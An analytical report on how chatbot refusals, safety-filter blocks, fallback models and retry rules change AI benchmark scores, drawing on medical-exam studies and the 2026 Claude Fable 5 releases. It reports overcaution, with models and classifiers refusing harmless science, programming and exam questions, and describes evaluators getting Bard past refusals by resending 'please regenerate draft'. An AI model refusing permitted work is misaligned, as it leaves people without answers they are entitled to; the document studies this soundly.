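Answered-only accuracy would be a fair estimate of the full score if chatbots refused questions at random. But a chatbot that refuses the hardest questions is scored on an easier set. If chatbot A would have got only 12 of its 30 refused questions right, its full score would have been 74%, so the answered-only figure of 80% is 6 points too high. Answered-only accuracy can also be too low if a chatbot refuses easy questions because they mention overdoses or show a naked body. If A would have got 27 of the 30 right, its full score would have been 81.5%.

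When a chatbot refuses questions, evaluators can still check how people or other chatbots did on them. *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics* (Kaczmarczyk, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2024) did this for 945 cases from the NEJM Image Challenge, to which the journal's readers had submitted more than 85 million answers. GPT-4V answered 718 of the cases (76%). On average, 50.0% of readers' answers were right for the cases it answered, compared with 47.6% for the cases it refused (p = 0.033). GPT-4V also tended to answer cases with smaller images and longer descriptions.

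Kaczmarczyk and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so GPT-4V could have scored at most 76%, even if every answer it gave had been correct. Three Claude 3 models answered every case and scored between 58.8% and 59.8%. To match the best of them, GPT-4V needed to get 78.7% of its answers right. The researchers concluded that all three Claude models were more accurate than GPT-4V, but under this rule a model can score lower because of refusals, errors, or both.

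Judging by the readers' results, leaving out the cases GPT-4V refused would not make the quiz much easier. Readers averaged 49.4% over all 945 cases, and dropping the refused ones would raise that by only 0.6 points. But a question's difficulty for people is only a rough guide to its difficulty for a model. Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, compared how hard about 6,500 text-only exam questions were for students and for models. The correlation was 0.32 for the first of the two German exams and 0.33 for the second, where 1 would mean that the same questions were hard for both.

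There is also reason to suspect a larger effect on GPT-4V. Buckley and colleagues found that GPT-4V did better on Image Challenge cases with longer descriptions, while people did about equally well at any length. GPT-4V was also more willing to answer the longer cases, so the cases it answered were probably easier for it than the readers' scores suggest.

In the brain-scan study, GPT-4o's pattern of refusals lowered its accuracy on the slices it answered. It answered about 75% of the slices that showed disease and 71% of those that did not. Among the slices it answered, it recognised only 30% of the diseased ones and 86% of the normal ones, so it more often answered the kind of slice it usually got wrong. Restoring the original mix of diseased and normal slices would raise its answered-only accuracy from 74.3% to 74.8%, enough to pass Gemini.

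That correction assumes that the refused slices were no harder than the answered ones of the same kind, but the other models' results suggest that they were harder. The researchers calculated each model's area under the ROC curve. For yes-or-no answers, this is the average of the share of diseased slices that the model flagged and the share of normal slices that it cleared. Guessing gives 50%. Gemini scored 58.5% on all slices and 60.5% on those that GPT-4o answered, while Grok's score rose from 56.3% to 57.9%. The slices that GPT-4o refused were harder for both models, so GPT-4o would probably have done worse on them than on the rest.

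Combining answers can also hide refusals. The 35,711 slices came from 1,793 scans, and GPT-4o answered at least one slice in each, so its response rate per scan was 100%. A scan counted as abnormal if a model flagged any of its slices, so refusing a slice had the same effect as calling it "normal". This helped GPT-4o on scans from healthy people, where it was right 42.5% of the time, compared with 31.1% for Gemini and 0.3% for Grok. On scans from patients with disease, refusals could only reduce the chance of a correct result.

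### Treatments in use

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) counted refusals as wrong in *Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm*. In April and May 2024 they gave ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 120 questions from a question bank for eye doctors. They asked again when a model refused, but Gemini still left two questions unanswered on the grounds that they contained inappropriate content. It scored 59 out of 120, or 49.2%. Leaving out the two questions would have raised its score to 50.0%, a small change compared with its gap to ChatGPT-4, which scored 82.5%.

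Even with two refusals, the denominators may be inconsistent. The paper gives Gemini's score on 27 questions about how diseases develop as 42.3%, which is 11 out of 26. Eleven out of 27 would be 40.7%, so the researchers may have dropped a refused question from this subtotal while counting it in the main score.

Brin, Sorin and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis*, asked GPT-4V to name the type of scan, the part of the body and any disease in 230 emergency-room images. They excluded 9, 13 and 14 images respectively because GPT-4V declined to interpret them or replied "unknown". On the remaining images, it named the type of scan correctly every time and the disease 35.2% of the time. Counting the excluded images as wrong lowers these scores to 96.1% and 33.0%. The score for scan type falls by more percentage points, despite fewer non-answers,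 because GPT-4V was much more accurate on that task.

GPT-4V failed to give an answer about disease more often for ultrasound images (8 of 74) than for CT scans (4 of 103) or X-rays (2 of 53). Ultrasound was also its least accurate category, at 9.1% compared with 66.7% for X-rays. If it had answered for every image and kept the same accuracy within each category, its overall score would have been 34.6%. Excluding the missing answers therefore raised the published score by about half a point.

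Some researchers report scores both with and without the questions a chatbot didn't answer. *The Potential of GPT-4 as a Support Tool for Pharmacists*, a 2023 analysis, compared GPT-4 with the passing criteria of Japan's pharmacist exam twice, first giving no marks for unanswered questions and then excluding them. Reporting both results is useful when an exam has a pass mark, since the scoring rule alone could turn a pass into a fail.

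Yudovich, Mainer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Enabled Large Language Models Interpret Selected Static Urologic Images?*, also analysed their results with and without refusals, and including refusals changed one result. In May 2025 they showed four chatbots 16 images of the urinary tract and nearby organs and rated each interpretation from 1 to 5. Copilot refused four images and Gemini refused all 16. In the round where a red arrow pointed to the important finding, they detected no difference between ChatGPT, Grok and Copilot on the 12 images that all three answered (p = 0.15). They detected a difference when they restored the other four images and gave Copilot the lowest rating for each refusal (p = 0.007). They argue that leaving refusals out understates the practical gap between the chatbots.

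The individual ratings give no sign that the images Copilot refused were harder than the others. Without the arrow, ChatGPT averaged 4.0 on both the four images Copilot refused and the other 12, and Grok averaged 3.75 on both sets. But four images are too few to prove much, and one researcher rated all the responses knowing which chatbot had produced each one.

Gemini gave no answers, so its strict accuracy was zero and its answered-only accuracy, which divides by the number of answers, was undefined. The researchers left it out of the comparison of interpretations and reported its refusal rate separately.

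The next table collects the cases where both accuracies are available or easy to calculate.

| Study and model | Task | Refused or unanswered | Answered-only accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do LLMs Have ‘the Eye’ for MRI?*, GPT-4o | Type of scan | 10,006 of 35,711 | 85.7% | 61.7% |
| *Do LLMs Have ‘the Eye’ for MRI?*, GPT-4o | Disease | 10,006 of 35,711 | 74.3% | 53.5% |
| Yudovich and colleagues, Copilot | Type of scan | 4 of 16 | 83.3% | 62.5% |
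| Brin and colleagues, GPT-4V | Type of scan | 9 of 230 | 100% | 96.1% |
| Brin and colleagues, GPT-4V | Part of the body | 13 of 230 | 87.1% | 82.2% |
| Brin and colleagues, GPT-4V | Disease | 14 of 230 | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Eye questions | 2 of 120 | 50.0% | 49.2% |

Researchers can handle unanswered cases differently within one paper. Buckley and colleagues counted GPT-4V's refusals as wrong in the Image Challenge, but removed two cases from the total because ChatGPT's website stopped accepting them during the study. In a separate set of long hospital cases, they dropped one that GPT-4V refused.

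When a question has no correct answer, a refusal cannot sensibly count as wrong. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* checked the effect of the one case that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused by removing it for every model, and the conclusion did not change. Removing a question for every model keeps the comparison fair, but if several chatbots refuse different questions, it can leave a small, unrepresentative set of questions.

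Researchers can also give credit for correct refusals. In *Creating Online Interactive Case-Based Learning Experiences From Educational Case Reports* (2025), doctors in specialist training put 210 questions to a chatbot that played out patient cases. The chatbot declined to answer 28 questions, 24 of them correctly because the case did not contain the information. The researchers judged all 182 answers appropriate and added the 24 correct refusals, for a score of 98.1%. Counting every refusal as wrong would have given 86.7%, and excluding refusals would have given 100%.

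### How often newer chatbots refuse

Most of the large effects above come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Refusal rates in more recent medical tests are usually much lower. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) sent 705 dental X-rays to three models in March 2026. Each model received every X-ray 12 times, with different patient details each time. GPT-5.4 refused 227 of 8,460 requests, or 2.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused none.

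Saravi and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but a refusal rate of 2.7% could not have lowered a score by more than 2.7 percentage points. Refusals were more common for some kinds of image. GPT-5.4 refused 14.2% of requests about X-rays on which experts had marked no disease, but only 0.1% of requests about X-rays whose main finding was deep decay. A test made up mostly of X-rays of healthy mouths could therefore have a much higher refusal rate than the average.

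These refusals look more like abstentions than policy refusals. The models had to fill in a form with an "unable to determine" field, and the researchers counted a response as a refusal when a model marked that field true. They attribute the refusals to content policy in one passage and to ambiguous images in others. The difference in refusals between healthy and badly decayed teeth fits ambiguity better, since a content policy would have little reason to treat the two differently.

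Exam questions produce even fewer refusals. In August 2025, *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models on 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused none. Grok-4 refused six, or 0.8%, all with images of identifiable body parts such as faces or genitals. With the help of clarification prompts, Grok-4 scored 95.6%. Counting the six refusals as wrong would have lowered its score by at most 0.8 points and left its rank unchanged, since it was already last.

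Full refusals were rare in other recent tests. Xiao and colleagues' July 2026 test of respiratory advice had none in 900 responses, and the medical ethics study had three in 900. At these rates, using strict rather than answered-only accuracy usually changes a score less than the normal variation between single-attempt runs.

High scores are an exception, because the gaps between models can be as small as the refusal rates. In Cirkel and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.31% on 3,747 questions from the first German exam and GPT-5.4 scored 98.48%, a difference of about 31 questions. If Gemini had refused questions at the rate that Grok-4 did in Japan, it would have lost about 28 correct answers and nearly all of its lead.

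A high refusal rate may also be partly caused by the test itself. Tian limited responses to 12 tokens, and the share that were unusable ranged from 0.1% for Llama-3.1-8B to 48.8% for Mixtral-8x7B. An earlier version of the paper described most of the unusable responses as genuine refusals. Tian withdrew that description after finding that 915 of the 932 unusable responses had stopped exactly at the limit, many of them while leading up to a rating.

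Refusals remain common in narrower areas, including pictures of faces and genitals, images with no clear finding, and subjects that a separate safety filter blocks. Some specialised chatbots also decline often, such as the cancer-information chatbots that answered as few as 36% of questions.

How often a model refuses may depend as much on how the evaluator reaches it as on the subject. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered for all 35,711 brain-scan slices through its API in late 2024. About five months later, Yudovich and colleagues used Gemini's public website, which refused all 16 of their images, citing content policy. They identified the model as Gemini 1.5 but did not record the exact build, so the model may have differed too. Either way, a low refusal rate through an API does not guarantee that website users will get an answer.

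## What happens when a safety filter, not the model, does the refusing?

When a safety filter blocks a question, the model may never receive it, so the refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. Evaluators faced this problem on a large scale in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

### The release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software, and Claude Fable 5 went on general release. Both have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 has extra classifiers that screen requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model or build a rival to it. Anthropic wrote that it had prioritised wide coverage so that it could launch sooner, and would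 work on precision later.

The result of a block depended on how the user reached the model. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the app told the user. Through the API, the user received only a refusal unless the developer had set up a fallback. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. An evaluator who didn't check the logs could mistake Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's.

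Anthropic said fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Evaluators saw it more often because their tests contain more science than ordinary chats. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 2% on GDPval-AA, which tests office work. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

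The ARC Prize Foundation published no verified score for Fable 5. Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, and the foundation would not expose its private reasoning test on those terms.

### Three ways to score a blocked question

Besides strict and answered-only accuracy, fallback allows a blended score, which credits the tested model with whatever the fallback model answers correctly.

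Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports blended scores, with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused. Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 had a blended score of 93.18% and ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

These two figures show that Fable 5 did well on the questions it answered. The gap between them, 37.6 points, is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after a block. Another 6.8% of questions had wrong answers, from one model or the other, so the filters must have blocked between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. Fable 5 answered the rest and got at least 89% of them right, so a reader who saw only its 94th place would underestimate its ability in science.

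The same change in scoring removed the 0.22 points that Opus 4.8's correct answers had contributed to the overall Vals Index, lowering it from 75.14% to 74.92%. The index covers many kinds of work that the filters seldom affected, so the average fell only slightly even though most answers in a few subjects were lost.

Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a blended score of 64.9 for the whole index, which put it first. The figures for Humanity's Last Exam give a rough idea of how much the fallback mattered. Fable 5 scored 53% there, just over 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the blocked 9% of questions as on the others, it supplied about 4 points of that 53%. Fable 5's strict accuracy would then be about 49%, still above Opus 4.8's own score. Fable 5 would have lost its lead only if Opus 4.8 had answered nearly all the blocked questions correctly.

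The evaluators who ran Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks with checkable results, separated "untouched" tasks from those in which Opus 4.8 had taken part. They reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, often after labelling a science question as cybersecurity or biology.

| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched by fallback | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
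| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | – | – |
| Composite | 22.0% | 24.0% | – |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a useful control because it did about as well on all the tasks as on the untouched ones, so the diverted tasks were probably no harder for it. The handover to a weaker model is therefore the likelier reason for the 17.6%. However, the published rates do not quite fit together. If 35% of the tasks were diverted, the composite would be 21.0%. A composite of 22.0% implies that about 15% were diverted, so the 35% may come from a different count.

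ProgramBench, a programming test, is an extreme case. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a 100% fallback rate for Fable 5. Its strict accuracy would be zero, and a blended score would just measure Opus 4.8 again, which scores 79% to 88% on the test. According to thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but no such block, scores 84% to 93%.

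### The 67 tasks that nobody blocked

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives two scores for each of five results, with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as the fallback models.

| Benchmark | Blended | Fallback counted as failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | 12.2 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 6.0 points |
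| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% | 1.0 point |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% | 1.0 point |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67% | 5.83% | 0.8 points |

SRE Bench has 262 tasks in site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running. A fallback model helped with 195 of them. Fable 5.1 solved 28 tasks alone, which gives the strict score of 10.69%. The blended score of 22.90% counts 60 tasks, adding the 32 successes in which a fallback model took part.

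That leaves 67 tasks without fallback. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of them (41.8%), compared with 32 of the 195 tasks (16.4%) that used a fallback model. The same run scores 10.7% if all tasks with fallback count as failures, 22.9% if their solutions count, and 41.8% if those tasks are excluded.

The 41.8% is not a reliable measure of Fable 5.1's skill at this kind of work, because the filters determined which 67 tasks it handled, and the selection was not random. Those tasks may have been easier than the rest, or Fable 5.1 may be better than its substitutes, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which. Other models' results on the same 67 tasks would help, just as readers' answers helped with the questions that GPT-4V refused. Without such a check, Fable 5.1's score with no filters could be anywhere from 10.7%, if it failed all 195 other tasks, to 85.1%, if it solved them all.

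The selection matters much less on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where fallback affected only 23 of 267 tasks. Vals AI's percentages correspond to 227 successes across all tasks (85.0%) and 211 successes on the 244 tasks without fallback (86.5%).

The selection problem was more severe for LatchBio, which makes software for analysing biological data. It ran Fable 5.1 through 10,552 attempts at biology tasks on the day of release. On one benchmark, TxBench-PP, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio said that small sample sizes and differences in difficulty between the attempted tasks made a numerical comparison with Opus 5 quite difficult, so it described individual tasks instead. In one, both models detected that a simple calculation overstated an effect because some of the samples contained the same compound, but only Fable 5.1 removed those samples.

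Refusals depended on the subject of the task. Fable 5.1 almost always refused work on pathogens, such as how viruses escape immunity, and it also refused some human genome analyses whose risks were less obvious. It never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. A biology benchmark's strict score therefore depends partly on which species its tasks involve.

### The same model behind different software

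The refusal rate can also change with the harness, the software that passes a model instructions and the results of its actions during a long task, even when the questions stay the same. When LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 on its SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, the model refused 49.3% of the time in the Pi harness and 16.8% in Claude Code.

If the model solved 60% of the tasks it answered in either harness, its strict accuracy would be about 30% in Pi and 50% in Claude Code, with none of the gap due to ability. With Opus 5, however, Claude Code produced more refusals than Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. LatchBio did not isolate the cause, but a harness adds its own instructions and affects how much raw data the model sees, and either could trigger a filter.

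On the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals were nearly instant, which suggests that a filter stopped the opening prompt. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these mid-task refusals, the model had opened a type of data file common in cell biology, so the file's contents may have triggered the block.

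Long tasks give a filter more chances to block a request. In a made-up example, a harmless task takes 50 requests, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one block is about 39%. In LatchBio's tests, Fable 5.1 refused every long task. Scoring is also cruder for long tasks, because strict scoring gives no credit for work done before a late block, while a blended score may credit Fable with a task that its substitute mostly completed.

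Evaluators may not notice that a filter has refused. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains how Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, handles refusals. They normally go on to scoring like any other output and typically receive zero, so they look the same as real failures. Evaluators can set Inspect to raise an error at each refusal, or to use a fallback model and record which model answered.

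Depending on its settings, Inspect can also break the single-attempt protocol by retrying automatically. One of its standard agents stops at a refusal by default, while another retries up to three times. Two research teams could therefore use the same questions, model and software and still handle blocked requests differently.

### The same model on different dates

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after its launch and restored it in July, when a US export ban ended. Users complained that the restored model was worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that the weights had not changed, but that a classifier was now passing some of the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

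Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, measured the effect on APEX-SWE, its software engineering benchmark. In June, Fable 5 solved 65.5% of the tasks, with a margin of error of 6.2 points (*Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*, 2026). The restored version scored 54.8%, a drop Mercor attributes mainly to a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless programming requests more often (*Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*).

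The pattern of losses supports that explanation. Scores for building and connecting systems fell by only 2 points, from 61.3% to 59.3%, while scores for finding faults from the records of a running system fell by 19.3 points, from 69.7% to 50.3%. Looking for faults resembles looking for security holes more than building does, so a cybersecurity filter would be more likely to react to it. On APEX-Agents, which covers professional services, the score hardly changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. If the model had become weaker in general, that score would probably have fallen too.

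These scores combined Fable 5's answers with Opus 4.8's answers to the blocked prompts. Falling back to another model can therefore reduce a filter's effect on a score without removing it. After the drop, Fable 5 still ranked first on the benchmark, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8.

Anthropic then loosened a different filter. On 7 August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred subjects such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A strict score on a biology test from June could be out of date by mid-August, although Anthropic had not retrained the model. LatchBio's results with Fable 5.1 came three weeks later, so specialists who worked near the barred subjects still met blocks after the reduction.

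The wording of a task may also matter. Ruby on Rails (2026), a web programming project, gave models a task phrased like a report from a penetration test, in which a hired expert looks for security holes. Fable 5 failed all three attempts, while Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the report. According to the project, the newer model seems less likely to mistake a security task for a security problem. Three attempts is a small sample, and both the model and its filters had changed, so the result cannot show which was responsible.

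### Capability or availability

The case for strict scoring is that people use the whole product, including its filter. A developer who sends a biology question to Fable 5 through the API, with the default settings, gets no answer. For that developer, 55.56% on GPQA Diamond is an accurate forecast, while 93.18% is the score with a fallback to Opus 4.8, which they have not set up. Counting Opus 4.8's answers toward Fable 5's score also credits one model with another's knowledge, even though Opus 4.8 is ranked separately. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists frequent fallbacks and refusals on harmless science questions among longtime Claude users' concerns about Fable 5.

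People who want to know what a model can do have good reason to reject strict scores, because a filter setting can change within weeks and a block gives no information about the model behind it. Blended scores are usually closer to the model's ability. Strict accuracy falls short of the full score by the share of blocked questions times the accuracy the model would have had on them, while a blended score falls short only by that share times the gap between the two models' accuracies on those questions.

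Say a filter blocks 40% of questions, and the model would get 95% of those right while its substitute gets 85%. Strict accuracy is then 38 points too low, while the blended score is only 4 points too low. If the substitute gets none of the blocked questions right, the two scores are equal. If it does better on them than the model would, the blended score is too high.

A company that controls the filters can measure their effect by testing the same model with looser ones. Anthropic's results table for Fable 5.1 includes Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, and paddo points to a 5.1-point gap between the two on Terminal-Bench. He argues that the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. In Vals AI's run, only 7 of the 23 fallback-assisted tasks failed, so removing the filters could have added at most 2.6 points if the other results had stayed the same. Different harnesses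 or run-to-run variation could explain why that maximum is below the 5.1-point gap.

Some tests require the unfiltered model. When Anthropic tested whether the new model could help someone make biological weapons, it did much of the work with a version that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. A strict score near zero would have measured the safeguards without showing how dangerous the model was. Depending on the test, the system card uses Mythos 5 to show underlying capability and Fable 5 to show what the public gets.

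The blended score better reflects what people get in the Claude app, where Opus 4.8 answers blocked questions. The strict score reflects what they get from the API without fallback. Neither is a good forecast for people whose questions differ from the test's, since the filter may often block a virologist's questions and never block an accountant's.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that evaluators should report what a developer can count on as well as the peak score. It also concedes that any score taken with the classifiers on describes a system that keeps changing. That is a reason to report the date and access route with a strict score, but not to discard it. For comparing products, the blended score is the better guide if the buyer will use fallback, and the strict score is better otherwise. For comparing models, the unfiltered result is best where a company publishes one, and the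 blended score is a reasonable substitute when blocks are rare or the fallback model is nearly as good.

### How evaluators treated Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Artificial Analysis still reports blended scores. In September it gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66 and reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of the output tokens. Its June figure was a share of tasks, not tokens, so comparing the two doesn't show that blocks had halved. A few blocks in long tasks can account for more tokens than many blocks on short questions.

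Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model, released in November, with "Default Fallback" in its name and a score of 65. This is not a decline from 66, because Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index in October with new, harder tests.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* mixes the two approaches in one table. It reports most scores with safeguards on, including 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. For two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test, the Fable 5.2 column contains only Mythos 5.2 results, labeled as such, so a Fable 5.2 customer should not expect the 89.6% listed for rediscovering known software flaws. In most Claude apps, Opus 4.8 answers requests that the cybersecurity filter flags, and Opus 5 answers those that the biology filter flags. API customers still have to set up fallback themselves. Security teams and life scientists can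 apply for looser safeguards.

The scoring problem now extends beyond the Fable models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 among the models whose classifiers can decline a request.

Vals AI published both kinds of score for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but as of mid-November 2026 it had not made this a general rule. Its *Methodology* covers task design, private test sets, costs and error bars, but has no policy on refusals or fallback. It warns that the error bars for single-run tests leave out differences between deployment settings. For Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, Vals AI gave an error bar of 1.94 points, while counting blocks as failures changed the score by 37.6 points.

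## What changes when a chatbot may answer again?

An evaluator who gets a refusal or a wrong answer can ask again. How this affects the final score depends on which responses lead to another attempt and which response counts. Evaluators use different rules for this, and the same chatbot can get very different scores under them.

### Three retry rules

Under the mildest rule, the evaluator asks again only after a refusal and scores the first answer that the chatbot gives. Let r be the chance that it refuses on any one attempt, a its answered-only accuracy, and k the largest number of attempts allowed. If the attempts are independent, the chatbot leaves a question unanswered only by refusing k times in a row, which has a probability of rᵏ. The response rate is therefore 1 − rᵏ, and multiplying it by the answered-only accuracy gives the score:

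Expected score when retrying only refusals = a(1 − rᵏ)

A chatbot that refuses 30% of the time and gets 80% of its answers right would score 56% with one attempt and 77.8% with three. More attempts can't raise its score above 80%, because the evaluator never replaces a wrong answer.

A more generous rule gives the mark if any of the k attempts is right. If p is the chance of a right answer on one attempt, the chatbot misses the mark only by failing every time:

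Expected score when any success counts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 60%, three attempts raise the score to 93.6%.

An evaluator can also run the whole test k times and average the scores. The expected score is then p, however many runs there are.

| Rule | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry only refusals (a = 80%, r = 30%) | 56% | 72.8% | 77.8% | 80% |
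| Count any success (p = 60%) | 60% | 84% | 93.6% | 100% |
| Average all runs (p = 60%) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A user at home can also retry after a refusal, because a refusal is obvious. But a user who gets three different answers usually can't tell which one is right, so the 93.6% applies only to users who can check the answers.

An older test of ChatGPT shows how much a score can depend on the scoring rule. For *Assessment of ChatGPT’s Compliance with ESC-Acute Coronary Syndrome Management Guidelines*, researchers asked 50 multiple-choice questions about treating heart attacks and related emergencies, then asked them again 30 days later. ChatGPT got 40 right the first time and 42 the second, with six answers changing from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Its score is 80% if only the first attempt counts, 82% if the two attempts are averaged, 92% if either answer can be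 right (46 questions), and 72% if both must be right (36 questions).

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers who test AI on programming and other computer tasks have standard names for these scores. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines pass@1 as the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Averaging several runs estimates this chance. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For a question with a 60% chance of success on each attempt, pass@3 is 93.6% and pass^3 is 21.6%.

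*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made pass@k well known. It tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. Current models are much stronger, but the paper's explanation of the gap still applies. It describes pass@k as the score of the best of k attempts when an "oracle" that knows the tests picks the winner.

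The researchers also tested Codex without the oracle. A further-trained version solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the tests were used to choose the best one, but 44.5% when the researchers chose the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. Most of the gain from 100 attempts therefore depended on using tests to identify a correct program.

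Programmers often have such tests, so pass@k can describe how they work, but patients and exam candidates don't have the answer key. Multiple-choice questions add another problem, because repeated guesses will eventually hit the right option. A chatbot guessing at random among four options would average 25% on one attempt, but would find the right answer to 57.8% of the questions within three.

To estimate pass@k, Chen, Tworek and colleagues run each problem more than k times. If c out of n runs succeed, they work out what share of all the possible groups of k runs would contain at least one success:

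pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose a chatbot gets a question right in two of five runs. Only one of the ten possible groups of three runs contains no right answer, so the estimate of pass@3 is 90%. Using the observed success rate of 40% as p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 78.4%, but this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

A much larger error comes from applying the formula to the average score for a whole exam. Milletarì and Kundu calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. In the invented 100-question exam used earlier, the average score was 70%, so the formula would give a pass@3 of 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. The true pass@3 is 77.5%, because the chatbot always gets 60 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and would answer an average of 17.5 of the 20 uncertain ones correctly at least once in three attempts.

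### Why more attempts help less than the formula predicts

In real tests, extra attempts can raise a score less than they would if the model were equally likely to solve every problem. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI tested GPT-5 on 290 difficult mathematics problems, running the full set 32 times. The model solved 29% in one run. With a 29% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 50% within two runs and 75% within four. It actually solved 35% and 39%, and only 46% across all 32 runs.

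Epoch AI then picked ten of the problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran it on each one 100 more times. It solved none of them. Newer models score far higher on FrontierMath, but some questions will still be harder for them than others, and retries do little for questions that a model almost always gets wrong.

This result does not prove that one run affected another, because differences in difficulty alone can make the formula fail for the test as a whole even when it is correct for each question. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) sets a stricter condition for a single question, treating the attempts as valid only if each is an independent draw from the model for the same prompt. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) lists other things that repeated runs can share, including a prompt template and the state of a cache (stored results that software reuses). Shared conditions make the runs succeed or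 fail together, so the chance that all succeed is higher than the formula predicts and the chance that at least one succeeds is lower.

Retries can also hide a difference between models. Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of the Qwen-3.8-27b model, before and after extra training, on about 500 tasks from five kinds of business. The training raised the average single-attempt score in every area, by between 3.9 points in retail and 14.5 in banking support. With five attempts per task, they no longer found a statistically significant difference overall, and with 20 attempts (pass@20) the two versions scored nearly the same. The training had mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve sometimes, an improvement that a user who asks only once would notice.

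### Asking again after a refusal

Retrying only the refused questions can change a chatbot's score by several points. In June 2023, Morreel, Verhoeven and Mathysen gave six chatbots 95 multiple-choice questions from the University of Antwerp's medical licensing exam (*Microsoft Bing outperforms five other generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, 2024). Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, refused 13 of them. The researchers had found by chance that typing "please regenerate draft" could make Bard answer, so they sent that message up to five times for each refused question. Bard then got seven questions right and two wrong, and still refused four.

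Bard's published score of 61%, or 58 out of 95, includes those seven answers. Its first responses alone would have earned 51 marks, or 53.7%. Bard came last either way, but the retries narrowed the gap to the next chatbot, Claude Instant, from nine marks to two. Three other chatbots refused one or two questions each but got no retry, because the phrase did not have the same effect on them.

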